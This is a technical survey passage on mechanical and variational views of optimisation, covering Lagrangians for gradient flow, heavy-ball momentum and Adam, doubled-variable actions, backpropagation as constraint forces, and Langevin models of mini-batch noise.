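The limit of heavy discounting is much older than its use in machine learning. In *Weighted Energy-Dissipation principle for gradient flows in metric spaces*, Rossi, Savaré and colleagues (2018) trace the variational idea back at least to Ilmanen's 1994 work. They minimise ∫ exp(−t/ε)(½|x′|² + f/ε) dt with only the start fixed, which is J with η = 1 and κ = γ = 1/ε. The Euler–Lagrange equation is −εx″ + x′ + ∇f(x) = 0, and if the run stops at a finite time, the velocity must also be zero at that time. As ε tends to 0, the minimising paths converge to gradient flow, at least along a subsequence. The proof covers non-convex losses and metric spaces that need not be vector spaces, under standard technical conditions. On the loss ½λx², the minimising path is 8 per cent slower than gradient flow when ελ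 = 0.1 and 1 per cent slower when ελ = 0.01.

Gradient flow also minimises the integral of ½|x′|² + ½|∇f|² exactly, without needing a limit, again among paths with the same two ends. Pehle and Slotine (2026) show this in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* by completing the square. The integral equals the drop in the loss between the two ends plus the integral of ½|x′ + ∇f|², which is zero only on gradient flow.

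### What planning explains about momentum and Adam

Vastola and colleagues overstate their case when they say that momentum follows almost automatically from planning over many steps because their equation contains an acceleration. Momentum in the heavy-ball method is a memory of earlier steps, so two runs at the same point can take different next steps if they arrived at different speeds. On the quadratic loss, the optimal velocity is a fixed multiple of the position, so the next step doesn't depend on how the learner got there, and the path never overshoots.

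The same holds for other known losses with this exponential discount. Let V(x) be the lowest discounted action of any path starting from x. Rossi and colleagues show that the minimising path is a gradient flow on V, so planning replaces the loss with a better one but adds no inertia. On ½λx² with γ = 0, this improved loss makes convergence depend on √λ, as in accelerated methods, but without oscillation. However, the learner has to know V, which depends on the loss everywhere the path will go.

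An example with two wells shows how much this knowledge matters. In one computation, the optimal path leaves a shallow well, climbs over the ridge and settles in the deeper one, but the computation fixed both endpoints in advance. An analysis of a similar loss with one parameter doesn't have this constraint. Without discounting, and with the lowest loss set to zero, the optimal speed is √(2ηκf(x)), which is positive even at the bottom of the shallow well, where the gradient is zero and a gradient method would not move. The learner moves because it already has information about the direction of the deeper well.

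To model a learner that has to infer the loss, Vastola and colleagues add running estimates m of the gradient and V of its variance, and assume that the curvature is proportional to V. They also assume that both estimates change slowly and drift towards zero without new observations, and that the parameters move with little discounting. The optimal step is then proportional to −m/√V, close to Adam's rule. The averaging retains information about past gradients, and the square root comes from the undiscounted rate √λ. The result depends heavily on the link between curvature and gradient variance, which they motivate with a simple model of drifting gradients in a quadratic loss.

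They also tested the undiscounted rule, −H^(−1/2)∇f, on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It generally did better than stochastic gradient descent and about as well as Adam or worse. The Hessian takes too much computation, so they instead divided each gradient by the root of a running average of its square. This is RMSProp, so the test provides little evidence about planning. They warn that their notion of optimal ignores memory and computation, and that a rule optimal in this sense may not be useful in practice.

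### Least cognitive action

An earlier theory, from Marco Gori's group at the University of Siena, tried to keep a growing exponential factor and still have something to minimise. Betti and Gori (2016), in *The principle of least cognitive action*, define the action of a learner as the integral of

exp(θt)[½ Σ mᵢ(Dxᵢ)² + cV(x)],

where V is the loss from the examples seen so far, θ > 0 sets the friction, and D is a differential operator, such as d/dt or a combination of several derivatives. The constant c decides how the loss enters. With D = d/dt and c = −1, this is the ordinary particle with friction, whose action is only stationary.

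For the action to be a quantity to minimise, c must be positive. With D = d/dt this fails, because the equation of motion then pushes the parameters uphill when solved forward from the start. Betti and Gori found that this push changes sign if D includes second derivatives. The equation of motion is then of fourth order, and positive c is necessary but not sufficient for its stability. The kinetic energy also involves acceleration, and the equation needs four starting values for each parameter.

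They acknowledge that the solution may still be stationary without being a minimum. The derivation also fixes the path at both ends, which a learner cannot do, so they solve forward from the start and rely on stability to make the starting values irrelevant in the long run. They mention the condition for a free end but leave it aside.

The paper does recover gradient descent. Each training example arrives as an instantaneous pulse, which pushes the parameters along the negative gradient for that example. The learning rate is c times the response to a unit pulse by the time the next example arrives. For D = d/dt, c = −1 and unit mass, each pulse sets the particle moving, and friction stops it after a distance of 1/θ times the gradient. If the examples are far enough apart, this is gradient descent with learning rate 1/θ.

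In the case Betti and Gori rely on for stability, however, the response fades to zero, so the parameters also forget old examples. The result is then only approximately gradient descent, and only when little of the response fades between one example and the next. The version that gives gradient descent most cleanly therefore uses the mechanical sign, for which the action has no minimum.

### *Physics of Learning*

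The broadest claim comes from Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, who postulate that learning algorithms in general are stationary paths of a "learning Lagrangian". For fitting a model with P parameters to data, they propose

(1/2P) ∇ℓ · F⁻¹∇ℓ − ℓ,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the data, and F is the Fisher information matrix. They call the first term kinetic energy and the second potential energy. The "position" in this Lagrangian is the function ℓ itself, spread over the space of parameters, and no derivative with respect to time appears.

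Its Euler–Lagrange equation therefore describes where learning should end and cannot describe a path. Guo and Schölkopf show that the equation holds where the average gradient of ℓ is zero and the average Hessian is −F, both properties of the best-fitting parameters.

The rule resembling Adam comes from a separate step, which sets the first term equal to the kinetic energy of an ordinary particle with mass 1/P and takes the velocity to be x′ = F^(−1/2)∇ℓ. But equating the two energies fixes only the particle's speed, so the direction is an additional assumption. Adam approximates F by a running average of squared gradients for each parameter.

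For the same reason, their prediction that stochastic gradient descent is inefficient because it violates the Euler–Lagrange equation does not follow, since an equation that does not include time cannot rank two paths to the same end point.

Two other parts of the paper are better supported, but neither determines how an optimiser should move through parameter space. One derives Bellman's equation, the basis of much reinforcement learning, from a constrained optimisation, as control theory textbooks do. The other chooses the data for a linear regression to reach a given accuracy with as few examples as possible. Guo and Schölkopf present their Lagrangian as a postulate and leave experiments to future work.

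## Which optimisers have no ordinary Lagrangian?

Gradient flow, Adam and many games in which several learners each reduce their own loss have no ordinary Lagrangian. That is, no function of the parameters, their velocities and time has an Euler–Lagrange equation whose solutions are exactly the optimiser's paths. Adding a second copy of every parameter gives them all an action. In November 2026, Holanda and Cunha used such an action to derive backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. But doubling the parameters gives almost any update rule an action, so having one is weak evidence about how the rule behaves.

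### When an equation comes from an action

The inverse problem of the calculus of variations is the search for a Lagrangian that yields given equations. According to *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014), Helmholtz posed it in 1887, a year after Sonin had solved it for a single equation, and Douglas solved it for two equations in 1941. *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego, 2026) credits Thoan Do's 2016 doctoral thesis with the fullest outline for any number of equations.

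Helmholtz's conditions rest on the fact that second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. The consequence is easiest to see with discrete steps. If an action S exists, the equation of motion at step k is the derivative of S with respect to x(k), so a small change in x(k+1) must change equation k by as much as the same change in x(k) changes equation k+1.

Write the heavy-ball method as

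x(k+1) − (1+β)x(k) + βx(k−1) + η∇f(x(k)) = 0.

In the heavy ball's equations, x(k+1) has coefficient 1 in equation k, and x(k) has coefficient β in equation k+1. These coefficients would have to be equal for the equations to be the derivative of an action, so the equations as written are not one. Multiplying each equation k by β^(−k) makes both coefficients β^(−k), the growing weight in the heavy ball's discrete action. For gradient descent the coefficients are 1 and 0, and multiplying the equations by nonzero factors cannot make them equal.

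The same test applies to two parameters at the same step. Polyak's 1964 method allowed a general vector field G(x) in place of ∇f(x). The test requires ∂Gᵢ/∂xⱼ = ∂Gⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of parameters, so G must be the gradient of some function. Campos and colleagues therefore obtain a Lagrangian for the method only after setting G = ∇f.

For continuous time, Barbero-Liñán, Farré Puiggalí and colleagues (2017), in *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems*, state Helmholtz's conditions in full. Take the equation

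M(t)x″ + C(t)x′ + G(x) = 0,

with a symmetric friction matrix C. The conditions then reduce to three requirements:

- the mass matrix M is symmetric;
- G is a gradient;
- C equals dM/dt, the rate at which the mass grows.

A Lagrangian with constant mass therefore cannot produce friction. This agrees with Bauer's theorem that no action yields the equations of a linear system with friction and constant coefficients. Multiplying the equation by exp(μt/m) avoids the theorem because the mass becomes m exp(μt/m), and its growth rate, μ exp(μt/m), equals the new friction coefficient.

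The inverse problem usually allows such factors, including an invertible matrix that mixes the equations, which makes the test much easier to pass. Barbero-Liñán and colleagues recall that a single second-order equation always has a Lagrangian. So any one-parameter rule that determines the acceleration from the position, velocity and time has a Lagrangian, whether or not it reduces a loss.

The test is more restrictive when there are several parameters. *A generalization of Szebehely's inverse problem of dynamics* (2013) gives the conditions on the multiplying matrix. If the force depends only on position and the matrix is constant, these conditions require the matrix times the force to be a gradient.

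### Preconditioners, weight decay and gradient flow

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to take longer steps in some directions than in others. With friction, the equation is

x″ + γx′ + P∇f(x) = 0.

P∇f is usually not a gradient. If f = x₁x₂ and P multiplies the second component by 4, then P∇f is (x₂, 4x₁), whose cross-derivatives, 1 and 4, differ. But if P is constant, symmetric and invertible, multiplying the equation by P⁻¹ turns P∇f into ∇f and makes P⁻¹ the mass matrix. The Lagrangian is then exp(γt)(½x′·P⁻¹x′ − f(x)).

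Decoupled weight decay also passes the test when the preconditioner is constant. This kind of decay shrinks the parameters directly, without passing through the momentum. Let parameter i have mass mᵢ and momentum pᵢ, and let ω be the strength of the decay. Then

xᵢ′ = pᵢ/mᵢ − ωxᵢ and pᵢ′ = −∂f/∂xᵢ − γpᵢ.

Eliminating the momentum gives

mᵢxᵢ″ + mᵢ(γ+ω)xᵢ′ + ∂/∂xᵢ [f + ½γω Σ mⱼxⱼ²] = 0.

Decoupled weight decay adds friction and a spring that pulls each parameter towards zero, with a stiffness proportional to the parameter's mass. Adding |x|² to the loss would instead give every parameter's spring the same stiffness. The difference matters only when the parameters have different masses.

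Gradient flow fails because it has no acceleration. A Lagrangian linear in the velocities can give first-order equations, but with one parameter the velocity cancels. For ℒ = a(x, t)x′ − V(x, t), the Euler–Lagrange equation is ∂a/∂t + ∂V/∂x = 0, which contains no x′. With two parameters, a linear Lagrangian can work. On the loss ½λ₁x₁² + ½λ₂x₂², take

ℒ = exp((λ₁+λ₂)t) x₂(x₁′ + λ₁x₁).

Varying x₂ gives x₁′ = −λ₁x₁, and varying x₁ gives x₂′ = −λ₂x₂. This is gradient flow, but the Lagrangian has no kinetic energy, and the loss no longer appears in it as a potential. The method works because varying each parameter gives the other's equation, and doubling the variables extends this idea to any loss.

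### Games with several losses

Suppose that one learner chooses x to reduce f(x, y) while another chooses y to reduce g(x, y), both with momentum. The combined force is a gradient only if ∂²f/∂x∂y equals ∂²g/∂x∂y. In a zero-sum game g is −f, so these derivatives have opposite signs. A Lagrangian nevertheless exists if the second learner has negative mass:

ℒ = exp(μt)(½|x′|² − ½|y′|² − f(x, y)).

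Its equations are x″ + μx′ = −∂f/∂x and y″ + μy′ = ∂f/∂y, as the game requires. The Lagrangian does not help the learners converge, because friction can now raise the energy ½|x′|² − ½|y′|² + f as well as lower it. On f = xy with μ = 1, the learners spiral away from the equilibrium at the origin, at a distance that grows as exp(0.3t). Increasing μ slows this growth but does not stop it.

Other games have no Lagrangian even with negative masses. Let the first learner reduce ½x²y and the second reduce xy, so that the forces are −xy and −x. Call the entries of the symmetric multiplying matrix a and c on the diagonal and b off it. Without friction, the conditions keep a, b and c constant along each path and also require

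ax = by + c.

Unless all three entries of the matrix are zero, the path must lie on a straight line in the plane of x and y. The learners' paths generally curve, so no matrix works. Friction multiplies all three entries by exp(μt), which does not change the conclusion.

### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, u of the gradient and v of its square, and takes steps proportional to −u/√v. In continuous time,

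x′ = −u/√v, u′ = a(∇f − u), v′ = b((∇f)² − v),

where a and b are averaging rates and every operation acts on each parameter separately. *Generalized AdaGrad (G-AdaGrad) and Adam* (2021) shows that explicit Euler steps of length η on equations of this type give Adam, with its usual coefficients β₁ = 1 − ηa and β₂ = 1 − ηb. Its version also has a time-dependent factor for Adam's start-up correction, and practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

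Since u is −√v x′, eliminating it gives

(1/a) d/dt(√v x′) + √v x′ + ∇f(x) = 0.

*Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) likewise describes Adam by a second-order equation. If v followed a schedule fixed in advance, this would be an ordinary particle with mass √vᵢ/a for parameter i and the Lagrangian

exp(at)[Σ (√vᵢ/2a)(xᵢ′)² − f(x)].

If Adam's v set each parameter's mass, parameters with large recent gradients would be heavy and move slowly. But v depends on the gradients of the particular run, so two runs can reach the same point at the same time and velocity with different values of v, and therefore different accelerations. An ordinary Lagrangian allows only one acceleration for a given position, velocity and time. In Lion and Muon, many different momenta give the same velocity, so two runs with the same position and velocity can also move differently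 afterwards.

Letting the Lagrangian depend on the past does not give Adam an action. Changing an early part of the path changes v and so all the later equations, but changing a later part cannot affect the earlier equations. Equations derived from an action must respond to both changes symmetrically. If we write v as a function of the path and put it into the Lagrangian above, the variation adds a force at each moment that depends on the particle's later speeds, so the result is no longer Adam and cannot be computed step by step. *From Adam to Adam-Like Lagrangians* (2026) comes closest to an action for Adam, giving Lagrangians for second-order dynamics that have memory and resemble Adam's.

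Adam does have a useful energy, the loss plus the kinetic energy of the particle with mass √vᵢ/a:

E = f(x) + Σ uᵢ²/(2a√vᵢ).

*A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) introduced an energy of this form. When one differentiates it, the products of gradient and momentum cancel, and what remains is

dE/dt = −Σ (uᵢ²/√vᵢ) [1 + (b/4a)(gᵢ²/vᵢ − 1)],

where gᵢ is the current gradient of parameter i. The second term in the bracket comes from the changing mass. When the gradient is smaller than its recent average, v falls, the particle becomes lighter, and at a given u its kinetic energy rises. The bracket is never below 1 − b/(4a), so the energy cannot increase if b is at most 4a. The common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 give b/(4a) = 0.0025, far inside this limit. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.5, b/(4a) is 1.25, and E rises whenever the gradient is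 close to zero. The 2018 paper gives a case of bad settings in which the energy always increases and the motion does not converge to a minimum.

A falling energy does not by itself give a convergence rate. *Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations* (2024) proves a stability result on strongly convex losses, but only under a further condition on Adam's path that strong convexity does not imply. *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam* (November 2026) derives an exact energy identity for a distribution of Adam particles without noise. The identity has the same two parts, energy lost through momentum and a term of varying sign from the changing scaling, and the paper proves that the energy converges.

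### A second copy of every parameter

An ordinary action cannot describe one-way effects such as friction or Adam's memory. Galley, Tsang and Stein (2014), in *The principle of stationary nonconservative action for classical mechanics and field theories*, show why with two oscillators joined by a spring-like coupling. The pair conserves energy, but the first oscillator can lose energy to the second. If we solve for the second oscillator and put its motion back into the action, the action averages the effects of past and future, so the resulting equation makes the first oscillator depend on its own future.

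Bateman found a way around this in 1931 for linear systems. He added a second variable that gains the energy that the first one loses, so the pair conserves energy and has an ordinary action. Galley extended the idea in 2013 to general systems by using two copies, x₁ and x₂, of the same variable. His Lagrangian is

Λ = ℒ(x₁, x₁′, t) − ℒ(x₂, x₂′, t) + K,

where K couples the copies and changes sign when one swaps them. The copies start at the same point and must agree at the end of the path, but nothing fixes where they end. An optimiser also knows its start and not its end, so this principle suits it better than the usual one. After deriving the equations of motion, one sets x₁ = x₂, a step that physicists call the physical limit.

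For constant mass and friction, the doubled Lagrangian is

Λ = ½m|x₁′|² − ½m|x₂′|² − f(x₁) + f(x₂) + ½μ(x₁′·x₂ − x₂′·x₁).

Its derivative with respect to x₁′ is mx₁′ + ½μx₂, which changes at the rate mx₁″ + ½μx₂′. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is −∇f(x₁) − ½μx₂′. Setting the two equal, and doing the same for x₂, gives

mx₁″ + μx₂′ + ∇f(x₁) = 0,

mx₂″ + μx₁′ + ∇f(x₂) = 0.

The friction on each copy is proportional to the other's velocity. With x₁ = x₂ = x, both equations become mx″ + μx′ + ∇f(x) = 0, the equation of a damped particle, although Λ contains no growing exponential. Setting m = 0 gives gradient flow, which has no ordinary Lagrangian.

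*Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (Aykroyd, Bourgoin and Le Poncin-Lafitte, 2025) refines the principle by also requiring the two starting velocities to be equal. The equations then imply that the copies are equal, because swapping the copies in any solution gives another solution with the same starting conditions, and only one such solution can exist.

The doubled system conserves an energy, which for the Lagrangian above is the energy of the first copy minus that of the second. This difference is zero when the copies agree, so it contains no information about the optimiser's own energy. The system also preserves phase-space volume. In Aykroyd and colleagues' example of a damped oscillator, areas in the plane of the physical position and momentum shrink, while areas in the plane of the differences between the copies expand at the same rate.

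The contact geometry of Bravetti and colleagues describes friction by adding one variable, the accumulated action S, instead of a second copy of the system. With the term γS that produces ordinary friction, the energy function H decays as exp(−γt). The contact equations also shrink volume, so dissipation is part of the geometry and doesn't have to be offset by a mirror system. Friction in these equations always points along the momentum, so contact geometry excludes more rules than doubling does, and describing a method with it is more informative.

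### Backpropagated errors as constraint forces

Holanda and Cunha write gradient flow, the heavy ball and Nesterov's method as doubled systems. For Nesterov's method they evaluate the loss of each copy at x₁ + hv̄ or x₂ + hv̄, where v̄ is the average velocity of the two copies and h the time step. In the physical limit this gives

mx″ + μx′ + ∇f(x + hx′) = 0,

with the gradient at the look-ahead point.

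They then ask how the gradient arises in a neural network. They treat each layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer, as additional massless coordinates, and the equations that define the layers as rigid constraints. Only the loss on the network's output acts as potential energy.

The two-weight network with output ab and target 1 shows how this works. Call the activations h₁ = a and h₂ = bh₁, so the cost is ½(h₂ − 1)². Leaving friction aside, the Lagrangian with its constraints is

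½m(a′² + b′²) − ½(h₂ − 1)² + δ₁(h₁ − a) + δ₂(h₂ − bh₁),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are Lagrange multipliers, whose variation enforces the constraints. Varying h₂ gives δ₂ = h₂ − 1, and varying h₁ gives δ₁ = bδ₂. These are the errors that backpropagation computes, starting at the output and working back. Varying the weights gives

ma″ = −δ₁ and mb″ = −h₁δ₂.

At a = 3 and b = 0.5, the output is 1.5, so δ₂ is 0.5 and δ₁ is 0.25. The forces on a and b are −0.25 and −1.5, the negative gradient of ½(ab − 1)².

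Holanda and Cunha compare the network to a robot arm. The weights are its joints, the activations are the positions of its links, and the cost is a load on its far end. Up to sign, the errors are the forces that the links carry, and the gradient is the force that the load exerts on the joints. They note that identifying errors with Lagrange multipliers is an old idea. In earlier versions, the network's depth played the role of time, whereas in theirs, time is training time and the layers constrain the optimiser's motion.

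For the doubled system they use Dirac's method, which builds the constraints into the rules for calculating rates of change. The method requires inverting a matrix that describes how the constraints affect one another. The inverse always exists in a feed-forward network, where each layer depends only on earlier ones. One block of it carries changes in the weights forward through the layers, and another carries the errors backward. Both blocks are the same for every optimiser in the family, although Nesterov's method adds a layer of constraints that couples the two copies.

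Holanda and Cunha tested the construction on a network with 3 inputs, hidden layers of 5 and 4 units, and 2 outputs, using 43 weights and 6 random training examples. With two copies of the weights and activations, plus their momenta, the system had 436 dimensions and 264 constraints. At random points, the rates of change agreed with those from ordinary backpropagation to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Without the constraints, the equations did not reproduce the gradient at all. They then trained the network by integrating the constrained equations, without a backward pass. While the copies stayed close, the weights agreed with ordinary training to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

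The copies do not stay close for ever. Subtracting the two equations of the doubled particle shows that the difference d = x₁ − x₂ obeys, while it is small,

md″ − μd′ + ∇²f(x)d = 0.

The friction has the wrong sign, so rounding errors grow. Along a nearly flat direction they grow as exp(μt/m), and in the test μ/m was 1. By t = 30, they had grown by a factor of about 10¹³, and the copies of the Nesterov run were 0.0014 apart. Their average was still within 10⁻⁹ of the correct path, because the separation affects it only to second order. When the friction was 3/t, which fades with time, the copies stayed within 10⁻¹³ of each other.

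Holanda and Cunha state that their theory covers continuous time, exact gradients on the full training set and feed-forward networks, so it does not cover the bounces of gradient descent at large learning rates. Mini-batches enter only as constraints that change with time. They suggest extending the theory to attention layers or shared weights but have not tested this. Their numerical test checks the algebra to high precision, but it is not evidence about which optimiser trains better, because the constraint matrix has the same form for all of them.

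### An action for almost any rule

Doubling works for far more than friction. Let F(x, x′, t) be any extra force and choose

K = (x₁ − x₂) · F(x̄, x̄′, t),

where x̄ is the average of the copies. Varying x₁ and then setting the copies equal adds exactly F to the equation of motion, because every other term contains the factor x₁ − x₂. The force need not reduce the loss or have any connection with it. Aykroyd and colleagues show that virtually any classical problem with given starting values fits the doubled form.

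Discrete rules are just as easy. Let x(k+1) = Φ(x(k)) be any update at all, and take the action

S = Σ p(k) · [x(k+1) − Φ(x(k))],

where p(k) is a second variable. Varying p(k) gives the update exactly. For gradient descent this holds at any learning rate, even though gradient descent has no discrete Lagrangian of its own. Adam also fits, if x includes both running averages. So does the rule x(k+1) = x(k) + 1, which never looks at a loss. Varying x(k) gives a companion equation for p, which for gradient descent is

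p(k−1) = (1 − η∇²f(x(k))) p(k).

This equation runs backwards in time, and if p is zero at the last step, it is zero at every step. The action of the actual run is then zero for every update rule.

An ordinary Lagrangian requires the field that drives the parameters to be a gradient, up to a mass matrix, and it ties friction to the growth of the mass. Doubling removes both restrictions, so a doubled action contains only what its author put into K. Aykroyd and colleagues also show that one can change the doubled Lagrangian in ways that shift the momenta but leave the physical motion the same, so the doubled form doesn't determine a unique kinetic energy for an optimiser.

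The doubled action is still useful when K is simple. Galley and colleagues use it to extend Noether's theorem, with K determining how each formerly conserved quantity changes. *Slimplectic Integrators* (2015) uses the doubled action to derive step-by-step methods for systems with friction, much as discrete Lagrangians give such methods for frictionless ones. The geometry these methods preserve is mainly that of the doubled system. The physical motion is generally not symplectic when there is dissipation, as *Introducing SINFONIA* (2026) notes when applying the idea to orbits.

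## What does mini-batch noise add to the mechanics?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The error in this estimate varies from step to step, so the particle receives random kicks as well as the force from the loss. These kicks keep it jittering around a minimum instead of coming to rest. In a single quadratic valley, its average kinetic and potential energies are equal, as they would be for a particle in thermal equilibrium. The comparison with heat fails for a whole network because the kicks are stronger in directions of high curvature and vary with the particle's position.

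### The damped equation with kicks

Let σ² be the variance of the mini-batch gradient along one direction. It is inversely proportional to the batch size. Each step adds a kick of typical size ησ, and the kicks of k independent steps have a total variance of kη²σ². On the clock t = kη this is ησ²t, so the random force has strength √η σ. Adding it to the finite-learning-rate equation for the heavy-ball method gives

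mx″ + μx′ = −∇f(x) + √η σ ζ(t), with m = η(1+β)/2 and μ = 1 − β.

Here ζ is white noise, a random force of unit strength that is independent from one moment to the next. Physicists call this the underdamped Langevin equation and use it to describe a small particle in a fluid, whose molecules both slow the particle and push it in random directions. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) uses it to model training.

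In a fluid, friction and kicks come from the same molecules, which ties their strengths together. At temperature Θ, in units of energy, the random force has strength √(2μΘ). Setting this equal to √η σ gives the optimiser a temperature of

Θ = ησ²/(2(1−β)).

Halving the batch size doubles the temperature Θ, and raising β from 0 to 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At equilibrium, the average kinetic energy in every direction is ½Θ, and in a quadratic valley the average potential energy is the same. *Higher-Order Damping Mechanisms with Applications in Optimisation and Machine Learning* (Karoni, 2024) uses temperature in this sense to control an optimiser, raising the friction as kinetic energy accumulates so that the particle cools faster.

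### One valley by hand

On the loss ½λx², gradient descent with noise ξ of variance σ² follows

x(k+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(k) − ηξ(k).

The new kick is independent of x(k), so each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − ηλ)² and adds η²σ². In the steady state these two changes balance. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for the steady-state average,

⟨x²⟩ = η²σ²/(1 − (1 − ηλ)²) = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

The step d = −η(λx + ξ) has the variance η²λ²⟨x²⟩ + η²σ², which simplifies to

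⟨d²⟩ = 2η²σ²/(2 − ηλ).

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the position variance for any number of parameters, with and without momentum, assuming only that the noise has a finite variance. The Langevin equation gives Θ/λ instead, which for gradient descent without momentum is too small by a factor of 2/(2 − ηλ). This factor is 1.05 at ηλ = 0.1, 2 at ηλ = 1 and 20 at ηλ = 1.9. Including the mass in the Langevin equation does not correct the error, because Θ/λ does not depend on mass. Momentum reduces the error. At β = 0.9 and ηλ = 1, the exact variance is 1.36 times the Langevin value, compared with 2 times without momentum.

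The average potential energy is ½λ⟨x²⟩. For the kinetic energy, take the mass η/2 and the velocity d/η. Both energies come to

ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)).

Average kinetic and potential energy are equal at every stable learning rate, including for the heavy-ball method with mass η(1+β)/2. Kunin and colleagues found the same equality in the Langevin model and compared it with the equipartition theorem, the physical law that gives each direction the same energy at equilibrium.

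However, average kinetic and potential energy are equal in any steady state, not only at equilibrium. In a steady state ⟨x²⟩ is constant, so 2⟨xd⟩ + ⟨d²⟩ = 0. Since ⟨xd⟩ = −ηλ⟨x²⟩, this gives ⟨d²⟩/(4η) = ½λ⟨x²⟩ for any noise distribution. Equilibrium also requires all directions to have the same temperature. Here the temperature along one direction, twice its average kinetic energy, is ησ²/(2 − ηλ). With η = 0.01 and two directions of curvature 1 and 100, the steep direction is about twice as hot if the noise variance is the same in both, and about 200 times as hot if the variance is proportional to the curvature.

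### Noise that follows the curvature

Real mini-batch noise is closer to the second case. Suppose a model with one parameter x predicts xc from an input c, and the training answers y contain random errors of variance s². The gradient for one example is (xc − y)c. Near the best x, xc − y is just the random error, so the gradient has variance s²⟨c²⟩. The curvature of the loss is ⟨c²⟩, so the noise variance is s² times the curvature.

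For neural networks, the relation between noise and curvature is approximate. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves it up to constant factors in the setting it studies. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a positive correlation between the two for diffusion models, without assuming a particular architecture.

If σ² equals aλ for some constant a, the steady-state variance is ηa/(2 − ηλ). This is almost the same in every direction until ηλ approaches 2, whereas a particle at equilibrium would spread less in steep directions. The optimiser therefore behaves like a particle in a round bowl, although the loss is a narrow valley. Kunin and colleagues call this bowl the modified loss.

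The noise also depends on position. If a model fits every training example exactly at a minimum, each example's gradient is zero there, and so is the noise. Kunin and colleagues treat a one-parameter example of this as a pathological edge case. But many large networks can fit their whole training set, so constant temperature is a doubtful assumption for them.

### Trained networks that keep moving

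Kunin and colleagues took five convolutional networks that had converged on the ImageNet image dataset and resumed training for ten passes through the data, using the small learning rates from the end of the original training. The length of each step stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting point grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps. Ordinary diffusion has c = 1, and physicists call diffusion with any other exponent anomalous.

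For the steps, the Langevin model predicts a mean squared length of

η²/(n(1 − β²)) times the total noise variance of a single example,

where n is the batch size. Kunin and colleagues estimated the noise variance once, for a ResNet-18 with η = 0.0001, β = 0.9 and n = 256. They then varied the batch size from 32 to 1,024, the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and β from 0.8 to 0.99, and the formula predicted the step length accurately throughout. This is weak evidence for the mechanical picture, because the same formula holds for any weighted sum of independent random gradients. It does show that noise dominated the steps and that its strength hardly changed between settings.

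Kunin and colleagues tested the modified loss more specifically by estimating the 30 directions of highest curvature for the ResNet-18. They followed the network's path in the first and the thirtieth, whose curvatures differ by a factor of about 6. At equilibrium, the path would spread about 2.4 times as far in the flatter direction, but the measured path spread about equally in both. In the plane of position and velocity, the path made noisy clockwise loops for each direction, with different frequencies, as the model predicts.

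Their explanation of the exponent c is less convincing. They attribute values below 1 to oscillations, which make successive velocities cancel, and values above 1 to velocities that stay positively correlated for a long time. But in a quadratic valley this correlation lasts only about ten steps at β = 0.9. An exponent above 1 over thousands of steps needs another cause, such as a slow drift down a nearly flat slope. A drift would also fit their finding that the exponent is higher when fitted to longer runs. They report that higher learning rates lowered the exponent, which they call slower movement through parameter space. But each step is longer at a higher learning rate, so a lower exponent need not mean a shorter distance.

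### Entropic forces

Noise also changes where the particle drifts. With exact gradients, a finite learning rate acts like the penalty (η/4)|∇f|². With mini-batches, the average squared gradient also includes the noise variance, and the modified loss becomes

f(x) + (η/4)[|∇f(x)|² + C(x)],

where C(x) is the noise variance summed over all parameters. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, call the second part an effective entropy and its push on the parameters an entropic force. The particle drifts towards places where the gradients fluctuate less.

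The two-weight network with output ab shows the effect. Its imbalance a² − b² is multiplied by 1 − η²r² at each step, where r is the difference between output and target. With exact gradients, r is zero at the minimum, so the imbalance stops shrinking there. If the target is instead 1 plus a random error of variance s² that changes at every step, r² averages at least s² and the imbalance keeps shrinking. For η = 0.1 and s = 0.5, it halves about every 280 steps. Although each noisy update points across the line of minima, the weights drift steadily along it towards a = b = 1, the flattest minimum.

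For a deep ReLU network, Ziyin and colleagues derive a balance between any two layers i and j:

η(⟨|gᵢ|²⟩ − ⟨|gⱼ|²⟩) = 2ω(|Wᵢ|² − |Wⱼ|²).

Here g is a layer's mini-batch gradient, W its weights and ω the weight decay. Without weight decay, all layers end up with the same mean squared gradient, which Ziyin and colleagues liken to equipartition. This balance also follows from the update rule. Each step adds η²|g|² to a layer's squared length and weight decay removes about 2ηω|W|², so in a steady state the net change from these two terms must be the same for every layer. The balance is therefore weak evidence for a thermodynamic theory of training.

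In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting the learning rate at pass 100 made the gradients larger. Ziyin and colleagues say only the entropic loss can explain this, since a lower rate weakens the penalty on large gradients. But a lower learning rate also lets weight decay shorten the weights in front of normalisation layers, and shorter weights have larger gradients.

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* connects the same penalty, (η/4)|∇f|², with the direction of time. On the loss ½λx², a step with learning rate η followed by one with −η moves the particle from x to (1 − η²λ²)x. The gap between these two positions is 2η times the slope of the penalty. Three other measures of irreversibility lead to the same penalty when η is small.

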